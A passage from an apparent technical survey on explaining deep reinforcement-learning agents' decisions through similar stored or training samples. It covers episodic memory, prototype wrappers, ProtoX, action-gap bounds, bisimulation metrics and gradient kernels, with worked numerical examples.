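The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero when two keys are identical. Suppose the car works this way, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the memory for braking has only three entries.

| Entry | Squared distance | Kernel | Weight | Stored value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
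| Smooth stop | 0.1 | 5 | 0.625 | 10 | 6.25 |
| Hard stop | 0.4 | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| Near miss | 0.9 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |

The Q-value for braking is 6.25 + 1 + 0 = 7.25. If the memories for coasting and accelerating give 7.0 and 2.0, the car brakes.

Here the sentence "I brake because of these earlier situations" describes the actual calculation, and an engineer can check it by deleting an entry, without retraining anything. If the smooth stop is deleted, the weights of the other two entries become 2/3 and 1/3, the Q-value of braking falls to 2.67, and the car coasts. The last column alone doesn't show an entry's full influence. The near miss contributes nothing to the sum, but deleting it would raise the Q-value to 8.29 because it takes weight away from the other two entries.

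The weights depend on the kernel as well as on the samples. Pritzel and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.001, which in this example would raise the weight of the smooth stop to 0.73 and the Q-value to 8.07. They chose their kernel over a Gaussian (radial basis) kernel because, when every neighbour is far away, the nearest one largely determines the value under a Gaussian kernel. With squared distances of 10, 12 and 15, the kernel $\exp(-\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2)$ gives the nearest neighbour 88% of the weight, while their kernel gives the three neighbours 40%, 33% and 27%.

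The lookup weights can mislead a viewer because they always add up to 1. They look as reliable in a state unlike anything in memory as in a familiar one, unless the display also shows the raw distances. A list of the top five entries can also mislead, because the agent averages 50 and the list may leave out most of the calculation. If all 50 are about equally far away, the top five have only about 10% of the total weight.

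The agent searches each action's memory separately, so it also finds the neighbours that gave coasting its value of 7.0. An explanation of the choice has to include those neighbours.

### Where the keys and stored values come from

A stored value of 10 looks like a record of what happened after the smooth stop, but it is partly an estimate. Pritzel and colleagues calculate it from the next $N$ rewards plus a bootstrapped value for everything after them:

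$$Q^{(N)}(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{N-1} r_{t+N-1} + \gamma^N \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+N},a')$$

The experiments used $N = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the final estimate is multiplied by $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The agent computes that estimate by looking up the memories it has at the time. Each stored value may therefore depend on other entries, which depended on earlier ones.

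Suppose the recorded rewards after the smooth stop added up to 6.3, and the lookup 100 steps later returned 10. The stored value is then $6.3 + 0.37 \times 10 = 10$. If different memories had made the lookup return 5, the stored value would be 8.15. The present Q-value of braking would then drop from 7.25 to about 6.1, and the car would coast. Those older memories may not be among the present neighbours, so a complete list of the neighbours and their weights may not include them.

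The agent also trains on batches from a smaller replay buffer of 100,000 states, and the gradient steps adjust the keys and values in the memories as well as the image-processing network. After enough steps, a stored value may differ from any return the agent ever calculated, and a key may no longer match what the current network would produce for the original screen. The memory doesn't contain the screens themselves, so an engineer who wants to display the neighbours has to save the images separately and keep track of which entry each one belongs to.

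When a memory is full, the agent overwrites the entry that has gone longest without appearing as a neighbour. Unlike in an ordinary replay buffer, an old experience can stay throughout training as long as lookups keep returning it. But overwritten experiences may still have shaped the image-processing network, and through it the distances used to select the current neighbours.

Pritzel and colleagues compared their agent, which measures distances between learned features, with an earlier one, model-free episodic control, which also averages the values of nearest neighbours but compares screens through a fixed random projection that roughly preserves pixel distance. Across 57 Atari games, the agent with learned features had a median score of 54.6% of human level after 10 million frames, and the earlier agent had 45.4%. After 40 million frames, the scores were 83.3% and 61.9%. The agents also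 differ in other ways, such as how they calculate stored values, so the features may not account for the whole gap. Pritzel and colleagues report that the difference is especially large in games where a few pixels determine the value of an action.

The memory made learning much faster at first. After 10 million frames, an ordinary deep Q-network reached 15.7%, and one with prioritised replay reached 22.4%. By 40 million frames, the network with prioritised replay had reached 89.0% and overtaken the memory-based agent. Anyone who adopts this design for its explanations may have to accept weaker play after long training.

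Similar samples can also be used in training but not in decisions. *Theoretically Principled Deep RL Acceleration via Nearest Neighbor Function Approximation* (Shen and Yang, 2021) estimates the value of a state from the closest stored sample and uses the estimate to train a separate policy network, which chooses the actions. The estimate relies on the assumption that nearby state-action pairs have similar Q-values. Once training ends, the policy network can act without the stored samples, though they influenced what it learned.

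### Learned keys that are not samples

A formula that averages stored values by similarity need not contain any real experience. Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, adapted the memory design into a network they call i-DQN. It has 20 keys per action, each with a value between −25 and 25. The program draws the values at random once and never changes them. It also starts the keys as random vectors, but gradient descent then moves them to wherever they help the network predict returns. The Q-value is again a weighted average:

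$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(h\cdot h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(h\cdot h_j)}$$

This resembles the lookup in neural episodic control, except that no key corresponds to a state the agent has encountered. A key for "right" with a value of 25 acts as the centre of a cluster of states in which the agent expects a return of 25 from moving right.

Annasamy and Sycara visualised the keys with a decoder, a network they had trained to turn a state's features back into an image of the screen. For MsPacman, the decoder produced yellow blobs in many places, which they interpreted as positions of the player's character that the agent had memorised. They had not trained the decoder on keys, so the images may also reflect how it handles unfamiliar input.

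As a test, a program used the reconstructed images to choose actions. It compared the current screen with every image by cosine similarity, calculated Q-values from those similarities, and picked an action. On the colour version of MsPacman, the best of the four kinds of decoder matched the agent's action in only 30.76% of cases. On the grey, reduced-size version, the best score was 19.87%.

Annasamy and Sycara compare the 30.76% with about 11% for random guessing among nine actions, but this baseline is too easy to beat. They also report that three actions made up nearly 65% of the agent's choices, so the most common action must account for at least about 21%. Always guessing that action would be right equally often, and the pictures do only modestly better. Some of the failure may come from comparing whole images, which works badly when small objects matter. The low score shows that the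 pictures are a poor guide to the agent's choices, but the calculation with the keys themselves remains exact.

The pictures were still useful for forming hypotheses. Since the agent seemed to have memorised positions, Annasamy and Sycara placed an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves with high confidence. In Space Invaders, it had learned to shoot at a triangular formation of ships from the left, and it did the same when they turned the triangle upside down, although this no longer cleared the ships. They concluded that the network had learned shallow features and didn't model how objects interact. They made these test screens by hand and report only a few, so the examples show that such failures happen, but not how often.

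Giving the decoder's accuracy ten or a hundred times more weight in training improved the images but reduced the MsPacman score by nearly half.

### Wrapping a trained agent in prototypes

Prototype-wrapper networks again use real states, and very few of them. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduced the design, which replaces the last step of a trained agent with a comparison to example states, called prototypes. *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* (Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, 2023) describes how the mechanism works.

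1. An engineer takes a trained agent and keeps its encoder, the layers that turn a state into features. The encoder stays as it is.
2. A person picks one or more prototypes for each action and sets by hand how much each prototype counts towards each action.
3. The program adds a small linear layer, called a projection, for every pair of action and prototype.
4. It trains only the projections, so that the new network's actions match those of the original agent.

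For action $i$ and prototype $j$, the network compares the projected features $z_{i,j}$ of the current state with the prototype's $p_{i,j}$ and adds up the similarities:

$$\mathrm{sim}(z_{i,j},p_{i,j}) = \log\frac{d_{i,j}^2+1}{d_{i,j}^2+\varepsilon}, \qquad a'_i = \sum_j W'_{i,j}\,\mathrm{sim}(z_{i,j},p_{i,j})$$

Here $d_{i,j}$ is the distance between them, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant and $W'$ contains the weights set by hand. Suppose the car has one prototype per action, every weight is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. If the squared distances to the prototypes for braking, coasting and accelerating are 0.1, 0.5 and 4, the scores are 2.30, 1.08 and 0.22, so the car brakes. The projections were trained to copy the agent's actions, not to predict rewards, so the scores are not Q-values.

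*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023) uses the same procedure for an energy storage controller. After training, its program saves the projected prototypes, so the controller doesn't have to process the example states again at each decision.

The engineer now has two agents, the original and the wrapped one. The prototypes are part of the car's driving decisions only if the wrapped agent drives. If the original drives, the wrapped agent is just another imitation of it. Borzillo and colleagues found that in Pong, a wrapped agent chose the same action as the original deep Q-network 88.93% of the time. In about one decision in nine, the wrapper would therefore have given reasons for an action the original didn't take. The wrapped agent also scored lower in Pong, with 10.72 points against 11.94, though the two were level in a car-racing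 game.

Training adjusts the projection for braking until a state lands close to the braking prototype whenever the original agent brakes. Calling a state "similar to the braking prototype" therefore means little more than that the agent brakes in that state. The prototype adds information only if a person can see what it has in common with the state and the network responds to that same feature. A picture of a sharp bend may suggest that the car brakes for bends, even if the projection measures the car's speed.

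### Prototypes that the program chooses

Picking prototypes by hand takes expertise and is hardly possible when a state is a long list of joint angles. Borzillo and colleagues instead learn the prototypes during training and allow several actions to share one. Their program starts from the centres of clusters of states in which the agent took a given action. These prototypes are abstract vectors with no picture, so after the first ten rounds of training, the program replaces each one with the nearest real example every second round.

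The timing of this replacement can matter greatly. In a simpler variant that replaced the prototypes only once, at the end of training, the mean squared error between the wrapper's car-racing actions and the original's was 343.8, compared with 2.88 for an otherwise identical variant with regular replacement. In Pong, the late replacement did slightly better. A real state near a learned prototype can therefore be a poor substitute for it in the calculation, which is a reason for caution with any display that shows the nearest real example while the network still uses the abstract vector.

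Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, choose the prototypes in a separate step before training the wrapper. They run the trained agent and record its features and actions. They then train a small network to place states with the same action close together and states with different actions far apart, while preserving the local shape of the data. The network also learns one central vector per action. They take the recorded state nearest to each centre as the prototype, and train the wrapper with these prototypes fixed.

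Their wrapped agents scored about as well as the originals in six environments, including a simulated humanoid with 17 continuous controls. Simply using the cluster centres as prototypes did badly, scoring −19.47 points in Pong against 14.96 for the new method. Hand-picked prototypes scored 10.72 in Pong, but Vamshi and Yang took that figure from the earlier work rather than rerunning the test, so this comparison is less controlled than the others.

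In Vamshi and Yang's test, the original Pong agent scored 12.07 and the wrapped agent scored 14.96, so the wrapped agent must be making some different decisions. These improve its play but make it less suitable for explaining the original agent. Vamshi and Yang present it as an advantage that the wrapper need not copy the original completely.

One prototype per action is also very few. A car may brake for a red light, a pedestrian or a sharp bend, and a single picture can show only one of these. With one prototype per action and equal weights, the network simply picks the action whose prototype is closest, each measured through its own projection. Most of the work of distinguishing situations then takes place in the encoder and the projections, which the picture doesn't show. (*ProtoX*, a prototype method that explains an existing agent from outside, tries to account for visually different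 states that lead to the same action.)

These prototypes are real states from games the original agent played after its training had ended, so it didn't learn from them. Vamshi and Yang call them training samples because they are used to train the wrapper. Removing one could change how the wrapped agent behaves, but it can't show which experiences the original agent learned to brake from.

### How far the guarantee extends

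Neural episodic control and prototype wrappers guarantee that the last step of a decision uses the displayed samples. Anyone with the distances, the stored values or weights, and the formula can reproduce the result, and an engineer can predict exactly how altering an entry will change it. A monitor beside the network offers no such guarantee, because altering a snapshot changes only the monitor's prediction. The arithmetic in i-DQN is just as exact, but it doesn't include any samples that could be shown.

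The guarantee doesn't cover how the network learned the features that decide which samples count as close, or where the stored values came from. If the car's encoder gives the fallen motorcyclist and a patch of shadow similar features, as in the earlier example, the memory for coasting will return harmless shadows. The car will drive on, and its explanation will correctly list those shadows as the samples it relied on. The engineer can delete them from the memory, but the next lookup will return other shadows until someone trains the encoder to distinguish the two.

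## What does closeness between two inputs say about their Q-values?

If an encoder gives a fallen motorcyclist and a patch of shadow nearly the same features, the last layer can't give them very different Q-values. An engineer can calculate how much the Q-values could differ for a given distance between features. Similarity between the images themselves guarantees almost nothing about their Q-values. Two states can also have equal Q-values and little else in common. Some researchers have instead defined distances between states using the task's rewards and transitions, and these distances limit how much the states' true values can differ.

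### How far the action gap can move

In an ordinary deep Q-network the last layer is linear:

$$Q(s,a) = w_a\cdot\phi(s) + b_a$$

Here $\phi(s)$ contains the activations of the last hidden layer, $w_a$ is the weight vector of action $a$ and $b_a$ is a constant. The gap between the chosen action $a$ and an alternative $b$ is

$$g(s) = (w_a-w_b)\cdot\phi(s) + b_a - b_b$$

The constants cancel when one subtracts the gap in another state $s'$. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

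$$|g(s)-g(s')| \le \lVert w_a-w_b\rVert_2\,\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert_2$$

Suppose the Q-value of braking exceeds that of coasting by 0.3, and the difference between their weight vectors has a norm of 2. In a stored state at feature distance 0.1, this gap can differ by at most 0.2, so braking must still have the higher Q-value. At distance 0.2 the gap can differ by 0.4, which is enough to put coasting ahead. Braking is guaranteed to stay ahead only at distances below 0.3/2 = 0.15.

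Every alternative action has its own limit, and the second-best action doesn't always have the smallest one. If the Q-value of accelerating is 6 below that of braking and the norm for that pair is 50, the limit for accelerating is 6/50 = 0.12. The chosen action is certain to stay the same only within the smallest limit.

The action may stay the same even beyond the limit, because movement at right angles to $w_a-w_b$ leaves the gap unchanged. The engineer doesn't need the bound for a stored state, because running the network gives the exact gap. The bound is useful because it covers every state within the limit, including states nobody recorded. It also gives a scale for judging distances. "Distance 0.2" means little to a viewer on its own, but a display could mark which of the five neighbours lie within the limit.

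Cosine similarity offers no such guarantee because it ignores the vectors' lengths. Suppose the activations contribute 0.8 to the gap and the constants contribute −0.5, so the gap is 0.3. In a state whose activations point in the same direction but are half as large, the gap is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the car coasts even though the cosine similarity between the two states' activations is 1.

### Why the same bound fails for pixels

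To extend the bound to pixels, the engineer needs to know how much the encoder can stretch a distance. A Lipschitz bound is a number $L$ such that two outputs never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between the inputs. The easy way to get one is to multiply together the largest possible stretch of each layer. If each of four layers can stretch a difference by up to 5, the product is 625. Multiplying by the last layer's norm of 2 gives 1,250, so a gap of 0.3 guarantees the same action only within a pixel distance of 0.00024. The smallest change to a single pixel in an ordinary 256-level image is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, so the bound doesn't cover any other image.

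The product is usually far too large, because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the change that the next layer stretches most. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) notes that spectral normalisation, which limits the stretch of each layer separately, is known to give conservative bounds. A tighter calculation can lower the bound only so far, because a network that plays well has to react strongly to some small changes. In Seaquest, for example, a few pixels determine whether the player loses a life by surfacing.

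Researchers protecting agents from sensor noise and tampering have found tighter methods. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calculates a guaranteed minimum for each Q-value by tracking the possible input changes through the network layer by layer. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) shows how to certify that a deep Q-network's action stays the same for every input in a small region around an observation. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) uses a network whose action scores can't change by more than the largest change in any input. The action then stays the same if every input changes by less than half the gap between the top two scores, because the best score may fall while another rises by the same amount. *CROP* (2021) smooths the Q-values,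 which makes them steadier but shrinks the gap between the top two actions. All of these certificates concern slight changes to one observation. Two screens from different moments of a game usually differ much more, so the certificates rarely apply to a retrieved neighbour.

### Screens that look alike but get different actions

An agent can change its action between two almost identical frames. In *ProtoX*, Ragodos, Lin and colleagues call a state a "flip point" if the agent's action there differs from its action one step earlier. In one of their examples, Mario runs towards a green pipe, and the agent starts a jump in the next frame. In a deep Q-network, a small change in Q-values can cause this. If the value of braking falls from 8.0 to 7.9 while the value of coasting rises from 7.9 to 8.0, the car switches from braking to coasting. If the later frame is the query, the earlier frame would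 match it closely in both pixels and Q-values, but would be a poor precedent for coasting because the agent braked there.

Ragodos and colleagues distinguish visual similarity from scenario similarity. Two states belong to the same scenario if the agent takes the same action in both for similar reasons. Jumping over a pipe and jumping over a hole look different but could be the same scenario.

Their explainer needs only recorded states and actions, not access to the agent's network. They first train an encoder on groups of four states. The second and third states are both close in time to the first, but the second received the same action as the first and the third received a different one. The fourth comes from a distant part of the game. Training places the first state nearer to the second than to the third by at least a set margin. For example, if the squared distances from the first state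 to the second and third are 1.0 and 1.5, and the margin is 1, the loss is 1.0 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, and training continues until the loss reaches zero. A similar term separates the third state from the fourth.

They then freeze the encoder and add a linear layer that learns from the agent's actions. A penalty keeps this layer close to a transformation that preserves distances, so the layer can bring some visually different states together without undoing what the encoder learned. In the encoder's output, the 30 states nearest to a frame of Mario jumping over a hole showed the same kind of jump. In the added layer's output, the nearest 30 also included jumps over a pipe.

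The rest works much like a prototype wrapper that learns its own prototypes. The program also merges duplicate prototypes, which reduced their number from 350 to 17 in the first Mario level.

The table shows how often the explainer chose the same action as the agent. The plain network is an image classifier that learned to copy the agent without prototypes.

| | Pong | Seaquest | Mario 1-1 | Mario 8-3 |
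|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoX, all states | 95% | 96% | 93% | 95% |
| ProtoX, flip points | 84% | 87% | 94% | 89% |
| Plain network, all states | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Plain network, flip points | 80% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

The flip points are the harder test because a copy that always repeated the agent's previous action would be wrong at all of them and right everywhere else. ProtoX's error rate roughly triples at flip points in Pong and Seaquest, but it still predicts most of the actions there correctly, so its features do separate frames that look nearly the same. Ragodos and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed, so small differences mean little. Their agents also learned with PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, so the results concern actions and not Q-values.

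High fidelity doesn't show that two states belong to the same scenario. The definition of a scenario refers to the agent's reasons, but the explainer only has the agent's actions. The explainer can group pipes with holes because the agent jumps at both. If the agent jumped at pipes because of the pipe and at holes because of a cloud that happened to be overhead, the recorded data would look the same.

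One of their demonstrations has this problem. They trained a Mario agent that never jumped and always ran into the first enemy. ProtoX matched the fatal frame to one from the start of the game, where the path was clear. When they masked parts of that prototype, only the sky seemed to affect the similarity, so they concluded that the agent relied only on the sky. But masking tested only the explainer. An agent that never jumps is easy to copy from almost any feature, so the explainer may have relied on the sky even if the agent did not. Annasamy and Sycara had better evidence for their claim that i-DQN learned shallow features, because they altered the screens and observed what the agent itself did.

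### Situations that look different but have equal values

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and consider three states with one action each. In state X, the action earns 9 and ends the episode. In state Y, it earns nothing and leads to state Z, where the action earns 10 and ends the episode. The value of Y is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as the value of X, even though the screens for X and Y could look completely different.

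A well-trained network outputs 9 for both but learned the two values from different experiences. The transition from X ended the episode, so its training target was the recorded reward. The transition from Y had a reward of 0, so its target of 9 came from the network's own estimate for Z, which it had learned from other transitions. An explanation of Y that shows X as a precedent therefore misleads about where Y's value comes from, even though the values match. If a designer cut the reward in Z to 5 and training continued, the value of Y would fall to 4.5 while X stayed at 9.

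### Merging states without changing their Q-values

One way to define similar states is as those an agent could treat as a single state without losing anything. Grouping states this way is called state abstraction. If the simulated car's state included the colour of the car in front, the agent could ignore the colour, because it affects neither rewards nor what happens next.

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the existing definitions into one framework. An MDP, or Markov decision process, formally describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, a workshop paper, reviews five types of abstraction from this framework, which differ in what the merged states must share. The strictest requires that, for every action, merged states have the same reward and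 the same probability of reaching each group of merged states. A looser one requires only equal optimal Q-values for every action, and the loosest requires only the same best action. X and Y meet the Q-value requirement but not the strictest one, because their immediate rewards are 9 and 0.

A neighbour explanation could use any of these tests, but they support different claims. If a neighbour passes the strictest test, every action would have had the same consequences in both situations. If it passes only the Q-value test, each action was worth the same in both, possibly for different reasons. If it shares only the best action, the same action, such as braking, was right both times.

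Exact matches are rare, and Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstraction can't help where no two situations are exactly alike. They study merging similar states instead. If the optimal Q-values of two states differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action, the gap between any two actions' values differs by at most $2\varepsilon$ from one state to the other, because one value can fall while the other rises. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, if the best action in the first state leads the next best by 0.3, it still leads by at least 0.1 in the second state, so the best action is the same in both. But this test requires the optimal Q-values, and a deep Q-network is trained on an Atari game because those values are unknown.

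### Bisimulation metrics

A bisimulation metric measures how similar two states are from the rewards and transitions alone. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, introduced these metrics because exact equivalence is fragile. A tiny change in one probability can turn two equivalent states into different ones, although their values hardly change. Under their metric, two states are close if every action gives similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close:

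$$d(s,s') = \max_a\Big(|r(s,a)-r(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot|s,a),\,P(\cdot|s',a)\big)\Big)$$

$P(\cdot|s,a)$ gives the probabilities of the next states. $W_d$, the Kantorovich or Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance over all ways of matching the possible next states of $s$ with those of $s'$. If every action has a single certain outcome, it is simply the distance between the two next states. A program can start with all distances at zero and apply the formula repeatedly until they settle. (Ferns and colleagues scale the two terms with constants, which changes the units but not the idea.)

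The distance bounds the difference in value:

$$|V^*(s)-V^*(s')| \le d(s,s')$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest optimal Q-value in state $s$. This follows because the recursion has the same structure as the Bellman equation. Two states can differ in value only through their immediate rewards or through the discounted values of what follows, and the metric counts both. The same argument bounds the difference between their optimal Q-values for each action, so the best action can't change if its gap is larger than $2d$.

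The three states from the earlier example show how the metric behaves. Let T be the state after the episode ends, where all rewards are zero.

- Z and T differ by a reward of 10 and nothing else, so $d(Z,T) = 10$.
- X and Y have rewards of 9 and 0 and lead to T and Z, so $d(X,Y) = 9 + 0.9\times 10 = 18$.
- X and Z have rewards of 9 and 10 and both lead to T, so $d(X,Z) = 1$.

Z is therefore a much closer neighbour of X than Y is, even though X and Y have the same value. Z seems the better choice for an explanation, since in both X and Z the agent immediately collects a final reward. The bound guarantees that inputs a small distance apart have similar values, but the example shows that inputs a large distance apart can have similar values too.

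If neighbours were chosen by this metric instead of feature distance, an explanation would cite precedents in which all actions, including the rejected ones, have similar consequences. The metric therefore suits the question of why the car braked instead of accelerating, but it is too strict for predicting what follows braking. If the car would hit a lorry by accelerating at one junction but cross an empty road by accelerating at another, the two junctions are far apart even if braking works identically at both. Ferns and colleagues suggested using the metric to choose prototypes for nearest-neighbour methods. *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (2008) defines a related metric that takes similarity between actions into account and gives a tighter value bound. Under such a metric, a left-hand bend could count as a precedent for its mirror image, with steering left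 matched to steering right.

The calculation requires the true transition probabilities and a comparison of every pair of states. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) estimate in *MICo* that each round takes on the order of $|S|^5|A|$ operations in practice, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. With 1,000 states and three actions, that is about $3\times10^{15}$ operations. Ferns and colleagues demonstrated the metric on a grid of 25 cells, but even then remarked that computing all the distances was impractical. When they used the metric to merge states, their error bounds loosened as the discount factor rose, and most deep agents use a discount factor close to 1.

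### Distances learned from stored transitions

Castro and colleagues made two changes so that an agent could learn a similar distance from its replay buffer. Their distance compares what happens under the agent's own policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions) instead of taking the worst case over all actions. It also draws the two next states independently instead of searching for the best way to match them:

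$$U^\pi(s,s') = |r^\pi(s)-r^\pi(s')| + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[U^\pi(s_+,s'_+)\big]$$

Here $r^\pi$ is the average reward under the policy, and $s_+$ and $s'_+$ are the next states. The exact calculation now takes about $|S|^4$ operations per round, or $10^{12}$ for 1,000 states. More importantly, the agent can skip it and learn by bootstrapping from random pairs of stored transitions. For example, if two transitions have rewards of −1 and −3, and the current estimate of the distance between their next states is 4, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6.

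The distance still bounds a difference in value, but the value is now the agent's expected return under its policy. This bound suits an explanation of the agent's behavior better than one on differences in optimal value. However, the distance no longer covers actions the policy never takes.

Because the draws are independent, a state with random outcomes has a positive distance from itself. To handle this, Castro and colleagues store self-distances in the lengths of the feature vectors and the remaining distance in the angle between them. A neighbour search that compares only the angles uses this remaining distance, which isn't guaranteed to bound the difference in value. Castro and colleagues give an example in which two states differ in value by about 1.8 but the remaining distance is only about 1.29. In randomly generated small tasks, the remaining distance exceeded the difference in value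 on average, but that doesn't guarantee that it does for any of the five neighbours displayed.

They added this distance to the training loss of an ordinary deep Q-network and four other agents, and overall scores on 60 Atari games improved for all five. But training with the extra loss produces a different network that may make different decisions, which is a problem for someone who wants to explain an existing agent. The engineer could leave the agent unchanged and train a separate encoder for the distance, but the states that encoder places close together might not be close together in the agent's own network.

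Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, examined five methods of this family on simulated robot tasks with added distractions, such as videos playing in the background. They measured how well an encoder ignored the distractions by comparing two average distances. One is between observations of the same underlying state with different distractions, $D_{\text{same}}$, and the other is between random pairs of observations, $D_{\text{random}}$:

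$$\text{denoising factor} = \frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{random}}+D_{\text{same}}}$$

If the averages are 4 and 1, the factor is 0.6. An encoder that completely ignores distractions scores 1. The factor would be a useful check for any neighbour display, since a low value suggests that the search may return states with a similar background.

Luo and colleagues also trained separate encoders with the distance loss alone. These filtered out some of the distractions, but fewer than encoders trained to predict their own next features. Two agents without a learned distance did well overall, while DBC, a widely used method based on bisimulation, did worst. Luo and colleagues list several reasons why learned distances fall short of the theory. For example, the formula describes the current policy, but the rewards come from a replay buffer filled by older policies. *A Survey of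 State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that DBC's features can collapse. Almost every stored state would then look like a close precedent.

*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that averaging over a policy's actions misses some differences between states. For example, if a policy picks two actions equally often, and they earn 0 and 10 in one state but 5 each in another, the average reward is 5 in both. The paper therefore measures similarity between state-action pairs, which is also the form a query takes. *SAVGO* (2026) compares state-action pairs too, but by the cosine similarity of features trained to reflect value. This takes less computation to learn than a full behavioural distance, but neighbours with similar values may get those values in different ways, as X and Y did.

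Most methods train the encoder to make feature distances match the target distances, as *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes. In *PAMD*, Roh, Bae and Choi (2026) also learn the distance function, and found that one that is too flexible can fit the targets without improving the features. When they froze an encoder and trained a flexible network on top to output the distance between two feature vectors, the error fell quickly even though the features couldn't change. A low error therefore doesn't show that the features themselves reflect similar behaviour. If a display ranked neighbours with such a network, the ranking could come entirely from the added network, which plays no role in the agent's decisions.

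Their own method restricts the distance to a weighted version of the straight-line distance:

$$\delta(z,z') = \sqrt{(z-z')^\top G(z,z')\,(z-z')}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the two feature vectors and the matrix $G$ sets how much each direction counts for that pair. With the encoder frozen, this version could not fit the targets well, so it had to improve the features. In a simulated running task, it raised the average score of a version of DBC from 350 to 524. The action-gap bound still requires the ordinary feature distance, because $\delta$ can be much smaller. With 50 features that all count equally, $\delta$ is only about a seventh of the ordinary distance.

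### What a value bound leaves out

A bound that holds for the exact metric applies to a learned distance only if the learned distance is accurate. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) proves a bound on the error of learned Q-values but assumes that the learned distance is within a fixed error of the true one. If that error is 0.5, two states at a learned distance of 0.2 may truly be as much as 0.7 apart. For a task with images, nobody can check the assumption directly because the true distances can't be computed.

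Even a perfect bisimulation metric concerns the optimal Q-values, and the network may have learned something else. If $e(s)$ is the network's error for an action in state $s$, then

$$|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)| \le e(s) + d(s,s') + e(s')$$

If two states are 0.2 apart and the network's error is 1 in each, its values for them can differ by 2.2, far more than the gap of 0.3 between braking and coasting. In Seaquest, the metric would separate states with a diver on board from states without one, although the network Zahavy and colleagues studied did not assign higher values to states with one.

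Randomising the network's weights also leaves the exact metric unchanged, because the metric depends only on the task's rewards and transition probabilities. It would give identical distances for two copies of the car trained in the same simulated city, even if their replay buffers shared no transitions. A learned distance, by contrast, depends on stored data, and *SAVGO* cites evidence that missing transitions can bias it. But this dependence comes from estimating the distance and doesn't show how the network learned to brake. To trace the value of braking to particular experiences, an engineer has to examine the training updates, for example with the gradient kernel.

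## Which training samples change a Q-value, and by what routes?

All inputs share the same weights, so a gradient step on one training sample also changes the query's Q-value. The size of the change depends on the gradient kernel and the sample's temporal-difference error. A sample can also act indirectly, by changing other samples' targets through bootstrapping or by changing the agent's behaviour and therefore which transitions it collects. Because of these indirect routes, a sample that looks nothing like the query can determine the agent's action, and deleting the query's nearest neighbour may change nothing.

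### The effect of one gradient step

Suppose the program trains on stored transition $i$, with state $s_i$, action $a_i$ and error $\delta_i$. The weights change by $\alpha\,\delta_i\,\nabla_\theta Q(s_i,a_i;\theta)$. If the step is small, the Q-value at the query $(s,a)$ changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient and this weight change:

$$\Delta Q(s,a) \approx \alpha\,\delta_i\,\underbrace{\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta Q(s_i,a_i;\theta)}_{k((s,a),\,(s_i,a_i))}$$

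The last factor is the gradient kernel. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) derived this relation to study why Q-values sometimes grow without limit during training. The relation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step, so it is inaccurate when the learning rate is too high.

Suppose one stored transition closely resembles the query, with a kernel value of 0.9, but has an error of only 0.01 because the network already predicts its target well. Another has a kernel value of 0.2 and an error of 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, training on the close transition moves the query's Q-value by 0.0009, while training on the distant one moves it by 0.02, about 22 times as far. Even a list of nearest neighbours ranked by the gradient kernel would include the close transition and leave out the distant one.

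The effect of a kind of transition also depends on how often it occurs. Achiam and colleagues average the formula over the replay buffer, which multiplies each contribution by the transition's share of the buffer. If transitions like the close one make up 20% of the buffer and transitions like the distant one 1%, their contributions are nearly equal, at $0.2\times0.9\times0.01 = 0.0018$ and $0.01\times0.2\times1 = 0.002$, each times the learning rate.

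The decision itself depends on the gap between the chosen action $a$ and an alternative $b$, which changes by

$$\Delta g \approx \alpha\,\delta_i\,\big[k((s,a),(s_i,a_i)) - k((s,b),(s_i,a_i))\big]$$

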